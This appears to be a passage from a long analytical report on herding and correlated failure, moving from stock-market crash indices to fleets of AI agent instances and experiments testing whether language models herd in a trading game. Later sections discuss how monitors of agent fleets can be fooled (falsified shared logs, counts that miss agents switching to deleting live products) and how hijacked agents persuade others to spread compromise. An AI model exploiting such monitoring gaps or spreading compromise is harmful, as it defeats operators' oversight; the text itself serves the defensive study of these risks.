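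Those figures assume that the researchers fixed the rule before looking at the data. The last crash in the sample was in December 2008, and the rule appears in a later preprint, *Predicting economic market crises using measures of collective panic* (Harmon, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2011). In *Prelude to Panic?*, a review on an investment-research website, LeCompte objects that the researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds and windows using data from the whole period. An investor in 1987 would not have known which threshold to use.

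The rule has at least four adjustable parts: the length of the window, the size of the fall, the requirement that $U$ rose beforehand and the definition of a crash. If each had five reasonable options, there would be 625 possible rules. If their results were unrelated, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score by luck would be about 1 in 24, compared with 1 in 14,950 for a single rule. Similar rules give similar results, so the true chance is probably lower. Nobody knows how many versions the researchers tried, if they tried more than one.

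The alarm's record depends heavily on the threshold. In April 1995 $R_t$ fell to −1.67 and no crash followed within twelve months, so a threshold of −1.5 would have produced a false positive. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge this and recalculate the probability of a lucky score. It rises to just under 0.0004 if 1995 counts as a false alarm, to just under 0.0005 if 2001 is left out, and to just under 0.002 with both changes, which is still small. But these corrections address only the two doubtful cases, not the choice of the rule.

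The result also held with windows of six, eight and ten months, and with random subsets of 70% and 90% of the stocks. Using half of the stocks produced one false alarm. These checks make it less likely that the score depends on one lucky choice of window, but they all use the same four crash periods.

Another weakness of the data before July 1999 is that they leave out companies that had disappeared by 2001. Harmon and colleagues didn't have the index's earlier membership lists, so they took the companies on the lists for 2001, 2004 and 2007 and looked up their returns back to 1985. The omission affects the calculations for 1987 and 1997, which are half of the crash periods, but it isn't clear whether it made co-movement look stronger or weaker.

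A low value of $U$ on its own was a poor warning. $U$ fell in 2000–2002 and stayed low for years, but no crash came until 2008. The market may have remained vulnerable throughout, as Harmon and colleagues say, but an operator who acted on the level of $U$ would have had to stay on alert for most of a decade.

### Tests on other data

The best test of a rule like this is to apply it unchanged to data from after it was set. The 2015 article could have done this with the four years since the preprint, but its data also end in 2010. In June 2018, Stacey and Bar-Yam, one of whom was on the original team, applied the method to new data in *The stock market has grown unstable since February 2018*. They found that $R_t$ had crossed −2 in the last week of May and wrote that, following the earlier work, one would expect a one-day fall of roughly 5–8% in the Dow within a year.

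No such fall came in the next twelve months. The Dow's worst day in that period was in October 2018, when it lost a little over 3%. It did not lose 5% in a day until March 2020, 21 months after the warning, when markets fell because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Stacey and Bar-Yam had cautioned that their prediction was not definitive. Their window was only 81 trading days, about two months shorter than the shortest in the original study. It also began on 5 February 2018, the day of the large fall that had prompted their analysis, so it covered only turbulent months. They were more confident that the market was in a poor state to cope if something serious happened. The episode is a false alarm for a version of the rule with a shorter window. The weaker claim about the market's ability to cope is hard to test, because an uneventful year doesn't contradict it.

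Nobody else seems to have published a direct test of the $U$ alarm on later crashes. Several studies have tested whether other measures of co-movement rise before a crash, with mixed results.

*Market-wide price co-movement around crashes in the Tokyo Stock Exchange* (Maskawa, Murai and Kuroda, 2013) is one of the more encouraging studies. The researchers took minute-by-minute prices of 213 large Japanese companies from 2007 to 2009 and extracted the movement that the stocks had in common. They estimated how strongly the volatility of this common movement fluctuated over a sliding window of about 83 trading days, and treated the result as the strength of collective behaviour. The market fell by more than 5% on 16 days, and the measure was rising on 15 of them.

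But 12 of the 16 falls came within about two months in late 2008, so there were far fewer than 16 independent events. Each large fall also entered the window used to calculate the measure, so it could raise the measure before the next fall. The researchers identified the three climbs by looking at the finished curve and set no threshold in advance. Because their data cover only crisis years, they can't estimate a false-alarm rate. The measure also did not rise sharply before the declines of March and September 2008, which followed the rescue of the bank Bear Stearns and the failure of Lehman Brothers. The researchers attribute those declines to outside shocks. A measure of self-generated panic should miss such shocks, but someone who relied on it would have had no warning of either decline.

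The Tokyo curve rose and fell in step with one that Maskawa had calculated for London in *Collective behavior of stock prices as a precursor to market crash* (2011). Panic might have spread between investors in the two cities, but they were also reading about the same global crisis. Maskawa found that news items containing the words "financial crisis" became more frequent before the October 2008 crash. No single item was dramatic enough to explain the crash, and Maskawa thinks that together they made investors more pessimistic. This steady bad news is also an obvious candidate for a common cause of the movements in both curves.

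Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, studied a much longer record, 115 years of the Dow. They used no herding measure, only the variance of the index around its trend and a closely related statistic. Both rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and before four smaller crises. They also rose seven times when no crisis followed. Five of those false alarms fall between 1945 and 1970, and only one, in 1990–91, falls within the 26 years that Harmon and colleagues studied, 1985 to 2010. An analyst who had seen only those 26 years would have thought the variance alarm much more reliable than it was, and the same could be true of $U$.

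Guttal and colleagues also looked for critical slowing down. A system close to a tipping point should take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, so each day's value should become more like the previous day's. They found no such trend before any of the four major crashes. This counts against Harmon and colleagues' description of a crash as a "critical transition", but it doesn't rule out herding. Guttal and colleagues suggest instead that the random shocks to the market were getting stronger.

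Warning signs that precede one crash can fail to appear before another. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency crashes, examined the same day-to-day similarity in several market variables. Before the October 2025 crash, this similarity tended to rise in measures of borrowing and trading flow but not in prices. Before the August 2024 crash, it tended to rise in prices but not in the other measures, so an alarm based on either crash would have monitored the wrong variables before the other.

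*The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested whether the variance and day-to-day similarity of small investors' trades over 20 days could predict changes in their herding. The predictions were barely better than guessing, scoring between 0.504 and 0.560 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The proposed explanation is that herding starts too abruptly for warning signs to build up. If so, an index that needs a year of data would be even less likely to catch it.

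Other results are more positive. *Lower spectrum of financial correlation matrices* (2026) reports that a new measure of market synchronisation predicts turbulence, though the method is meant to detect risk, not to forecast whether prices will rise or fall. Co-movement may well indicate how fragile a market is, but the evidence that it can predict when the market will crash is much weaker.

### The same curve without copying

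Even a perfect record of predicting crashes would not show that investors were copying one another. Harmon and colleagues infer copying from how well their formula fits the data, but the formula is a standard statistical distribution, the beta-binomial, which can arise without copying.

Suppose each day has its own probability $P$ that a stock will rise, which might be 0.8 on a day of good economic news and 0.3 on a day of bad news. Given $P$, each stock rises or falls independently of the others. Suppose also that $P$ varies from day to day according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the distribution's parameters are $U$ and $D$, the number of rising stocks follows exactly the formula above.

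In the two-stock market with $U = D = 1$, every value of $P$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that both stocks rise is the average of $P^2$, which is 1/3. The chance that both fall is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for a split. These are the same probabilities as in the copying model, but here neither stock affects the other.

Knowing which stocks rose would not help distinguish the two models either. The stocks are interchangeable in both, so every set of $k$ stocks is equally likely to be the set that rises. A day's complete list of rises and falls has the same probability under both models.

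The common-tendency version also shows what $U$ measures. Score each stock 1 if it rises and 0 if it falls. The correlation between two stocks' scores is the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of a single score. For a beta distribution this works out as

$$\text{pairwise correlation} = \frac{1}{U+D+1} .$$

With $U = D = 5.79$, the correlation is 0.08, and with $U = D = 1.24$ it is 0.29. The fall in $U$ between 2000 and 2008 is therefore a rise in the average correlation between stocks' daily directions, expressed on a different scale. Pairwise correlation also sets the floor in the variance formula of Ross and colleagues, whatever causes the correlation.

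Hansen and Zheng (2026), in *Systemic Correlation by Simple Counting*, make the connection to the beta-binomial and compare it with a rival model on real data. In the rival model, each stock's return combines a factor common to the whole market with the company's own luck, and no stock influences another. They fitted both models to 9,067 trading days of S&P 500 data from 1990 to 2025. The beta-binomial fitted slightly better, but the two models' estimates of co-movement never differed by more than 0.002 on the correlation scale. Hansen and Zheng don't claim that either model is exactly right. But the beta-binomial's fit doesn't establish imitation, because a model without imitation fits almost equally well.

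Harmon and colleagues also argue that if bad news had caused the 2008 crash, the distribution should have shifted towards falling stocks, with $D$ larger than $U$. Instead it stayed symmetric and became flatter, which they take as a sign that nervous investors were following each other in both directions. The symmetry is evidence against a year of uniformly bad news, but news that moved the whole market up on one day and down on another would also give a wide, symmetric distribution.

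Their model does not account for news that pushes most stocks the same way, such as an interest-rate decision. In the model, the mix of good and bad news stays fixed over the year and each stock responds to news separately, so news makes stocks move apart. A run of interest-rate decisions would therefore appear in the model as weak news and strong copying.

Borland (2009), in *Statistical Signatures in Times of Panic*, had used nearly the same count a few years before Harmon and colleagues. Borland subtracted the number of falling stocks from the number of rising ones and divided by the total. The result clustered around zero in normal times and had two peaks in panics, one on each side of zero. Borland's model attributes strong co-movement to a strong outside shock, with stocks starting to move together when the general sense of risk in the outside world passes a critical level. Harmon and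 colleagues instead attribute it to weak outside influence.

If $U$ is a form of correlation, it is unclear why it got a perfect score while the ordinary correlation had two false alarms and a miss. One possible reason is that the ordinary correlation depends heavily on a few extreme days. When Hansen and Zheng removed the ten days with the largest market moves from 2008, 2011 or 2020, the ordinary correlation fell by between 0.09 and 0.14, while their measure based on counting fell by only about 0.03. Ignoring the size of price changes could therefore make the alarm steadier. But across 36 years, the yearly changes in the two measures had a correlation of 0.94. Harmon and colleagues also calculated $U$ and the ordinary correlation from different sets of stocks, which may have affected the scores. Four crash periods are too few to tell whether $U$ was a better measure or scored higher by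 chance.

Hansen and Zheng's longer record also undermines the idea that a value near 1 identifies a crisis like that of 2008. Their yearly figures convert to $U$ values of about 0.97 for 2008, 1.13 for 2020 and 0.76 for 2011. (The 2008 value is lower than 1.24 because they used a different set of stocks.) Co-movement was therefore stronger in 2011, during the European debt crisis, than in 2008. Yet the Dow's worst day in 2011 was a fall of about 5.6%, smaller than any of the eight crashes in the original study. Hansen and Zheng's daily estimates of co-movement peaked in November 2008, October 2011 and March 2020, when each crisis was already under way. Co-movement could still have risen before the crises, but they did not test for this.

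An operator could easily calculate $U$ for a fleet whose instances make yes-or-no decisions, from the share that say yes on each task. A falling value would show that the instances were agreeing more often, but not whether this was herding or a common response.

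## How instances of one model differ from traders

Market records rarely show why traders acted alike, because nobody can see what each trader knew or rerun the day without the other traders. A company running a fleet of AI instances can often do both. But the instances have more in common than any group of traders, react faster and can all change at once. These differences affect how large a correlated failure can be and whether anything measurable comes before it.

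### Beliefs, motives and records

Two traders can read the same report and reach different conclusions because they have had different training, experience and losses. Two instances have identical weights, so in effect they start with the same beliefs. This makes the cascade example in one way more realistic for instances than for people, since Angela, Bob and Claire all began with the same belief about the asset. But it is less realistic for instances in that Angela's signal was independent of Bob's, so he could treat her purchase as new evidence. When an instance learns that another has recommended a software package, the recommendation may come from something in the other's inputs or from a tendency that both share. A recommendation that comes only from the shared tendency adds no evidence.

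Traders also have reasons other than learning to imitate each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models fund managers whose pay depends partly on their performance relative to their peers. They risk dismissal if they leave the consensus and then underperform, so losing money alongside everyone else is safer for them than losing it alone. An instance has no salary or career to protect, but its training or instructions may still make it defer to others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) draws this conclusion from the experiment in which language models began to cascade once their instructions told them to maximise profit. Because the operator writes the instructions, one edit could change how much a whole fleet herds.

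In a market, heavy buying raises the price, which discourages later buyers. Many fleets of model instances lack this check. For example, a free package doesn't become scarcer or more expensive when a thousand coding assistants recommend it.

When investors follow one another over several quarters, there are months in which someone could notice, but instances that read each other's messages can react within seconds. A new version of the model can also change every instance's behaviour at once, which has no close parallel among traders. A herding index would then need a new baseline, because a jump in agreement might come entirely from the new weights. Giving the new version to only some instances at first limits the damage if it is faulty and keeps the others as a comparison group.

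The operator's main advantage is that it can log an instance's inputs, including any messages from its peers, and the actions the instance attempted but did not complete. Cipriani and Guarino, by contrast, had to assume what private signals their traders received. Nagaraj and Lee recommend monitoring attempts because safeguards can hide a problem. If a filter blocks every harmful order, the completed orders look normal even while the instances keep submitting harmful ones.

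An operator can also use isolated replay, which reruns each instance on its own inputs with all traces of its peers removed. Suppose 80% of a fleet sold a stock. If 80% still sell in isolation, they were probably responding to the same news or acting on the same built-in tendency. If only 50% sell, peers probably influenced the other 30%.

Replay is difficult in practice. An instance may choose differently on a second run with the same inputs, so the operator has to repeat the replay many times. The provider may also have withdrawn the old version of the model. It can be unclear what counts as a trace of a peer. If an instance read a document that another instance had edited, removing the document takes away real information, but leaving it in preserves the peer's influence. A price that the fleet's own trades have moved poses the same problem.

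### How many independent opinions a fleet contains

The variance formula from Ross and colleagues follows from counting pairs. Suppose each of $N$ instances makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two instances' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the total error includes $\sigma^2$ for each instance and $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs. To get the variance of the average, divide by $N^2$:

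$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2 .$$

Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. If the errors were independent, an average of $n$ instances would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number of independent members:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho} .$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) traces this calculation to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers use it because people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so they learn less from a hundred interviews on one street than from a hundred spread across a country.

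At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand instances count as 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10, independent instances. A million also count as about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.01, a thousand instances count as 91, and at 0.5 they count as 2. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five different models with a correlation of about 0.52 counted as roughly 1.6.

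The correlation between the errors of one model's answers depends on whether it is measured on a single question or across many. When *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested numerical estimates, repeated answers from one model to the same question scattered independently around that model's usual answer. But the usual answer was often wrong, so across questions the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Averaging more answers from the model therefore reduces the scatter but not the error they share.

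The formula also shows how much weight an instance should give to agreement among its peers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agreeing peers provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, so an instance that treats all ten as independent gives their opinion more than five times too much weight.

The effective number is a poor guide to the risk of a fleet-wide disaster, because fleets with the same failure rate and correlation can differ greatly in how often most of their instances fail together. Suppose a thousand instances each fail on 1% of tasks and their failures have a correlation of 0.1. One possible cause is that about one task in a thousand makes every instance fail, while the other failures are independent. Another is that tasks vary smoothly in difficulty, following the beta distribution from the previous section. In that case, half or more of the fleet would fail together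 on only about one task in 20,000.

### Common shocks and reliance on peers

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, give a model that includes both a shared cause and influence between agents. The harm that agent $k$ does is

$$L_k = J + \lambda \bar{L}_{-k} + \xi_k .$$

Here $J$ is a common shock, such as a faulty update to the model that all the agents use. The average harm done by the other agents is $\bar{L}_{-k}$, and $\lambda$ is the share of it that agent $k$ passes into its own behaviour. The last term, $\xi_k$, is harm from the agent's independent mistakes.

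The first case is a fleet whose agents ignore each other, so $\lambda = 0$. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, each agent's own mistakes cause an average harm of 0.15, and in 3% of cases a common shock adds 1. The expected harm is 0.18. In a very large fleet, the agents' own mistakes average out to 0.15 every time, but the shock does not. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% with a shock and another 2% without one, so their average harm is 0.15 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75. Adding more agents cannot reduce this figure. Without the common shock, it would fall to 0.15.

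Reliance on peers multiplies the harm. Averaging the equation over the whole fleet gives

$$\bar{L} = \frac{J + \bar{\xi}}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\bar{\xi}$ is the average harm from the agents' own mistakes. At $\lambda = 0.5$ everything doubles. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it grows by a factor of 2.5, so the average harm in the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.75 to 1.875.

Without a common shock, however, a constant $\lambda$ raises a large fleet's average harm without making it less predictable. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the harm is 0.375 in nearly every case. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that anyone who treats communication between agents as a systemic risk must explain what the communication amplifies.

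They answer that reliance on peers may rise under stress, and they prove that this can create common risk even when every agent runs on a different model and no shock hits the agents directly. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the 3% of cases with stress. The average harm is then 0.15 / 0.9 = 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 under stress. Harm averages 0.292 in the worst 5% of cases and 0.173 overall, and adding more agents will not close that gap.

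The proof is correct, but the agents still face the same stressful conditions, which make them all rely more on each other at the same moment. Using different models does not remove that shared environment. The result also requires the agents' own mistakes to cause harm on average. If those mistakes pushed a price up as often as down and averaged zero, there would be no average harm to multiply.

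Splitting the fleet into groups would help if the groups came under stress at different times. In the illustration, 16 such groups cut the gap between the worst 5% of cases and the overall average from 0.119 to 0.023, and 64 groups cut it to 0.011. The benefit would disappear in a market-wide crisis, because it would hit all the groups at once.

Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that language models rely on each other more under stress, but nobody has tested this. They suggest repeating a standard herding experiment with less time, worse private signals or a larger penalty for being wrong alone. If $\lambda$ stayed the same, stress would not create the extra risk, and only the ordinary multiplier would remain.

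Agents can also persuade each other directly. A hijacked agent may send another a plausible request, and the recipient may carry it out with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee count how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. An outbreak dies out if this number is below 1 and can spread through much of the fleet if it is above 1. In their example, technical attacks alone give 0.8, which looks safe, but persuasion adds 0.4, and the total of 1.2 allows an outbreak to reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent can also spread the technical attack. If it can only pass on the persuasive message, the outbreak in this example dies out.

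Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers in these examples to illustrate the mechanisms. They did not estimate them from real fleets, where an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none. They also point out that an operator cannot tell from total harm whether a common shock, contagion or reliance on peers caused a failure. To find out, someone has to vary which instances can communicate with each other. An operator could block messages between randomly chosen instances and compare those instances with the rest of the fleet.

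### What an index would do before a failure

A herding index gives no early warning when a sudden trigger affects every instance at once, as in the example of the fraud-detection agents that all misread a new scam. If a false news report makes every instance place the same bad trade at noon, the index might jump at 12:01. That could help an operator limit the damage, but only after the failure had begun.

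A constant shared flaw produces a high index that doesn't change. With the invented package names, for example, the instances agree equally strongly every day, and their behaviour doesn't change before an attacker registers one of the names. An alarm would fire all the time if its threshold were below the usual level of agreement, and never if it were above. An operator can still use the level to judge how exposed the fleet is, but if the flaw affects only rare inputs, a record of ordinary tasks may not reveal the exposure.

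When a failure builds up through interaction, the index should rise before it. Nagaraj and Lee's equation can be used to work out how quickly. With no common shock and independent errors of equal variance, the average pairwise correlation depends on $\lambda$ and on how many agents respond to one another:

| Reliance on peers, $\lambda$ | Multiplier | Correlation among 1,000 agents | Correlation among 10 agents |
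|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

In a fleet of a thousand instances that all respond to one another, the correlation is still barely visible when reliance on peers is strong enough to double the effect of a shock. It rises steeply only as $\lambda$ approaches 1, which could leave little time to act. The correlation becomes visible much earlier when instances respond to a group of ten, so an operator who knows which instances read each other's output should calculate the index within those groups as well as across the whole fleet.

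The index can also rise when every instance works alone. If fraudsters send more messages that the model misreads, identical mistakes will increase even though the flaw hasn't changed. Replaying the messages to each instance in isolation could expose this, because the instances would make the same mistakes without their peers.

Book sales offer some evidence that shocks from outside a system look different from those that build up inside it. Sornette and Helmstetter, in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*, argued that many small disturbances can accumulate into a large shock when past events keep influencing later ones. Such a shock should grow gradually and fade slowly, while one from outside should arrive abruptly and fade faster. *The Dynamics of Book Sales* tested this by sorting sales peaks according to how sales had grown beforehand. Sales fell roughly in proportion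 to $t^{-0.7}$ after the abrupt peaks and $t^{-0.4}$ after the gradual ones, where $t$ is the time since the peak. Ten days after a peak, sales would therefore be about 20% of their day-one level in the abrupt case and 40% in the gradual case.

The pattern before a peak therefore helped predict what happened after it, as the theory required. But the test started from peaks that had already occurred. An alarm would also pick up sales that grow for a while and then fade without reaching a peak, and these would be false alarms. According to *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks*, the two kinds of shock can also leave similar traces and take careful work to separate.

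Even a clear build-up may be too fast to stop. Suppose each instance that picks up an error passes it to an average of 1.2 others in the next round of messages, in a fleet so large that the error rarely reaches the same instance twice. An alarm that fires when ten instances have made the error leaves about 11 rounds before a hundred have made it. If each instance passes it to two others, that falls to about three rounds. At five seconds per round, the lead time is less than a minute in the first case and about 15 seconds in the second. An automatic pause might work in that time, but a person reading a dashboard would probably be too late.

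### Agreement in calm and in stress

Meng and Chen's model predicts that AI-using institutions will differ from each other by about as much in a crisis as in calm conditions. In the model, each institution's AI system estimates an asset's value as

$$v + h\eta + \sqrt{1-h^2}\,\nu_i,$$

where $v$ is the true value, $\eta$ is an error that all the systems share, $\nu_i$ is institution $i$'s own error and $h$ measures how similar the systems are. Subtracting one institution's estimate from another's removes both $v$ and $\eta$. The remaining difference depends only on $h$ and on the institutions' own errors. Meng and Chen assume that $h$ comes from shared training data and designs, which a crisis does not change, so the typical difference should stay the same.

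In a contrasting theory, crises spread through borrowing. Institutions that have to sell assets to repay debts sell at different speeds, so their returns should move further apart.

To compare the predictions, Meng and Chen used the quarterly holdings that large American investment managers report to regulators. They divided the variance of the differences between institutions' returns in stressful quarters by the same variance in calm quarters. The ratio was 1.41 for institutions that did not disclose using AI and 1.08 for those that did, and the second figure was not significantly different from 1. This loosely fits the prediction. However, the data cover few crises and don't show what happened within a quarter, and a test this weak could easily miss a real change. The institutions' disclosures are also little evidence of how much AI influenced their trades.

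Institutions can become more correlated in stress even if the spread between them stays constant. Suppose the shared and separate parts of their returns both have a variance of 1. The correlation between two institutions is then 0.5. If stress raises the variance of the shared part to 4, the correlation rises to 0.8, but the differences between institutions stay the same size. Meng and Chen expect correlations to rise in stress. In the same filings, the similarity of large managers' portfolios was about a third higher than usual during the COVID-19 crisis of 2020.

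In Nagaraj and Lee's equation, each agent adds a share of its peers' average to its own behaviour, so reliance on peers moves the whole fleet up or down while barely changing the differences between agents. An index that measured only the spread between instances could therefore stay flat while imitation grew. If agents instead replaced their own judgement with that of their peers, the spread would shrink. Since nobody knows which description fits a given fleet better, an operator should track both spread and correlation.

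### What monitoring cannot catch

Some failures don't affect the quantity that an index measures. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of coding agents whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agents switch from deleting test files to deleting the live product, the count stays the same, and adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help.

Monitors can also share errors. If five of them read the same log, an attacker who falsifies the log deceives all five. The variance of their average reading follows the same formula as the variance of a fleet's average error, so adding monitors cannot reduce the variance that comes from shared errors. This is a reason not to rely on instances of the fleet's own model to monitor it.

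How often the monitors look matters as much as how well they see. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the average time to detect a harmful change is

$$\Delta\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{I}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between checks, $\alpha$ is the tolerance for false alarms and $I$ is the information that each check provides. They take $\alpha = 0.001$ and $I = 0.2$ for a trading agent whose borrowing will reach a dangerous level in 20 seconds. With a check every tenth of a second, detection takes about 3.5 seconds. With a check every 30 seconds, it takes about 17 minutes, long after the damage is done. CSAD regressions that need years of daily returns are far slower still.

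Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when an action is instantaneous and irreversible, such as sending a payment, monitoring can't lower the probability of disaster. Only prevention can, such as removing the agent's permission to make large payments. But their proof assumes that nothing the operator does while the fleet is running can change the rate of these events. If a herding index rose before a wave of bad payments and the operator suspended payments in response, the rate would fall. The result is a good argument for limiting permissions in advance, since many disasters will come without warning. It doesn't settle whether a useful early warning is possible, because it assumes that operators can't lower the rate by acting on one.

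### The case for using one model

Shared errors don't necessarily mean that a fleet should always use many different models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture, in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type. In their main example, hiring, critics worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a candidate it rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is the same either way, so the same number of people will be left without one.

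Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and their algorithms rank the candidates at random. A given candidate has a one in three chance of going without a job whether the firms share an algorithm (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use different ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings).

They also question how much diversity different algorithms would add, because developers often train them on overlapping data and firms give them the same CVs. A shared algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination, since its ranking directly determines who gets hired. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how their rankings interact and which firm hires first.

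A single system can even outperform many separate ones if it combines their information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which each firm had an independent, imperfect estimate of every candidate's ability. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of these estimates, slightly worse hires when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they all used the same unaveraged estimate.

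How much averaging helps depends on how independent the estimates are. The errors in the simulation had a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts this to 0.16, but only to 0.37 if the estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Combining the answers of many instances of one model would therefore help much less than the simulation suggests, unless the instances had different information.

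Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture can discourage exploration. They consider people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly early on by chance, everyone who shares that record may abandon it and never learn that it was better. Groups with separate records are less likely to all make this mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that such groups identify the better option more often over a long enough period. Instances that share a record could get stuck on the worse option in the same way.

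Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture is strongest where opportunities are limited. Firms can't all hire the same person, so even identical rankings lead them to different candidates. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more people. A fleet of coding assistants is more like the juries, because every assistant can install the same malicious package. But monoculture still has one advantage for the fleet, because an operator who finds a flaw in the shared model can correct it in every instance with a single update.

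## Controlled experiments on whether AI agents follow one another

Market records don't show what each trader knew, but an experimenter can control it. If every participant gets a private signal of known accuracy and can see what earlier participants did, the experimenter can tell who followed the signal and who followed the crowd. Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, ran this kind of experiment with finance professionals. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated it with language models.

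### A trading game with known signals

Participants trade an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each participant gets a white or a blue signal. White, the good signal, appears 70% of the time when the asset is worth 100 and 30% of the time when it is worth 0, and blue appears the rest of the time. Participants can see the price and all earlier trades, but not one another's signals. In each of eight periods, every member of a group of eight chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. A computer then picks one member to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price.

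Participants say what they would do with each signal, so the experimenter sees both decisions. Someone who would buy with a white signal and sell with a blue one is following the signal. Someone who would buy with either is ignoring it, and is herding if most earlier trades were purchases or going against the crowd if most were sales.

In one version of the game, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed to 0 or 100. The market maker therefore takes full account of each trade when setting the price, and traders should always follow their signals. After one purchase the price is 70. A trader with a white signal now values the asset at about 84 and should buy, while one with a blue signal values it at 50 and should sell.

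In the other version, herding can be profitable because the market maker moves the price cautiously, as in the model fitted to Ashland's trades. The market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that the value has changed, so the price reaches only about 58 after two purchases. A trader who has a signal knows that the value has changed and that the earlier buyers probably had signals too. Even with a blue signal, this trader should value the asset at about 69 and therefore buy.

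Hansen and Lee used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each trading group consisted of instances of one model. The table compares the average results of the four models with the results of the 32 professionals in the original experiment.

| Share of decisions | Professionals, change certain | Models, change certain | Professionals, change uncertain | Models, change uncertain |
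|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Herding | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The remaining decisions were mostly to trade on one signal and do nothing on the other, or not to trade at all. Hansen and Lee estimated the professionals' herding rates by simulation, because the original article doesn't give an exact breakdown.

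The models never herded, and the professionals rarely did. The two groups differed more in how often they used their signals, which also varied a lot between models. When the change was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals.

Hansen and Lee asked the models to explain their decisions. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the model calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone, getting 70 for a white signal and 30 for a blue one. An instance that calculates this way will buy at a price of 15 even with a blue signal, which explains why the models sometimes traded against the crowd. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but here they fit the decisions.

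The same calculation produced the 97% in the other version, where the price stayed close to 50. That figure overstates how good the models' judgement was, because herding would have been more profitable in 37% of those decisions. The models also followed their signals more than 99% of the time when the price was fixed, as in the cascade example with Angela and Bob, so they avoided bad cascades by ignoring evidence that they should have used.

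After Hansen and Lee added a prompt explaining when herding was the most profitable choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with an uncertain change. Their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The share of decisions in which herding was the best choice also rose, from 37% to 82%, probably because each herding trade made the record more one-sided for the next trader.

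Prompting the models to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits changed their behaviour little. An operator is therefore more likely to cause herding by telling instances when to trust the crowd than by giving them a financial goal.

Another variation produced a correlated failure without any imitation. Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 sold on every good signal and bought on every bad one. Llama 3 began to follow the crowd in some decisions, while Claude 3.7 gave similar results with either colour scheme.

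The LSV measure could not have detected Claude 3.5's failure. When the asset is worth 100, about 70% of traders get the good signal, so about 70% of a group buys if it reads the colours correctly, and about 70% sells if it confuses them. The measure ignores direction, so with a baseline of 50% it gives both groups the same score.

In other experiments, models did follow others. Ren and colleagues contrast Hansen and Lee's results with Fin-Bias, in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their context. The populations of agents in Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment also followed visible popularity counts. The results may differ because the trading game states how accurate its signals are, which gives a model something to calculate. Songs have no such measure of quality, so the popularity counts may have more influence. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Newer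 models may also behave differently, since all four models in the trading game date from 2024 or early 2025 and the change from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 was already large.

### Agreement without contact

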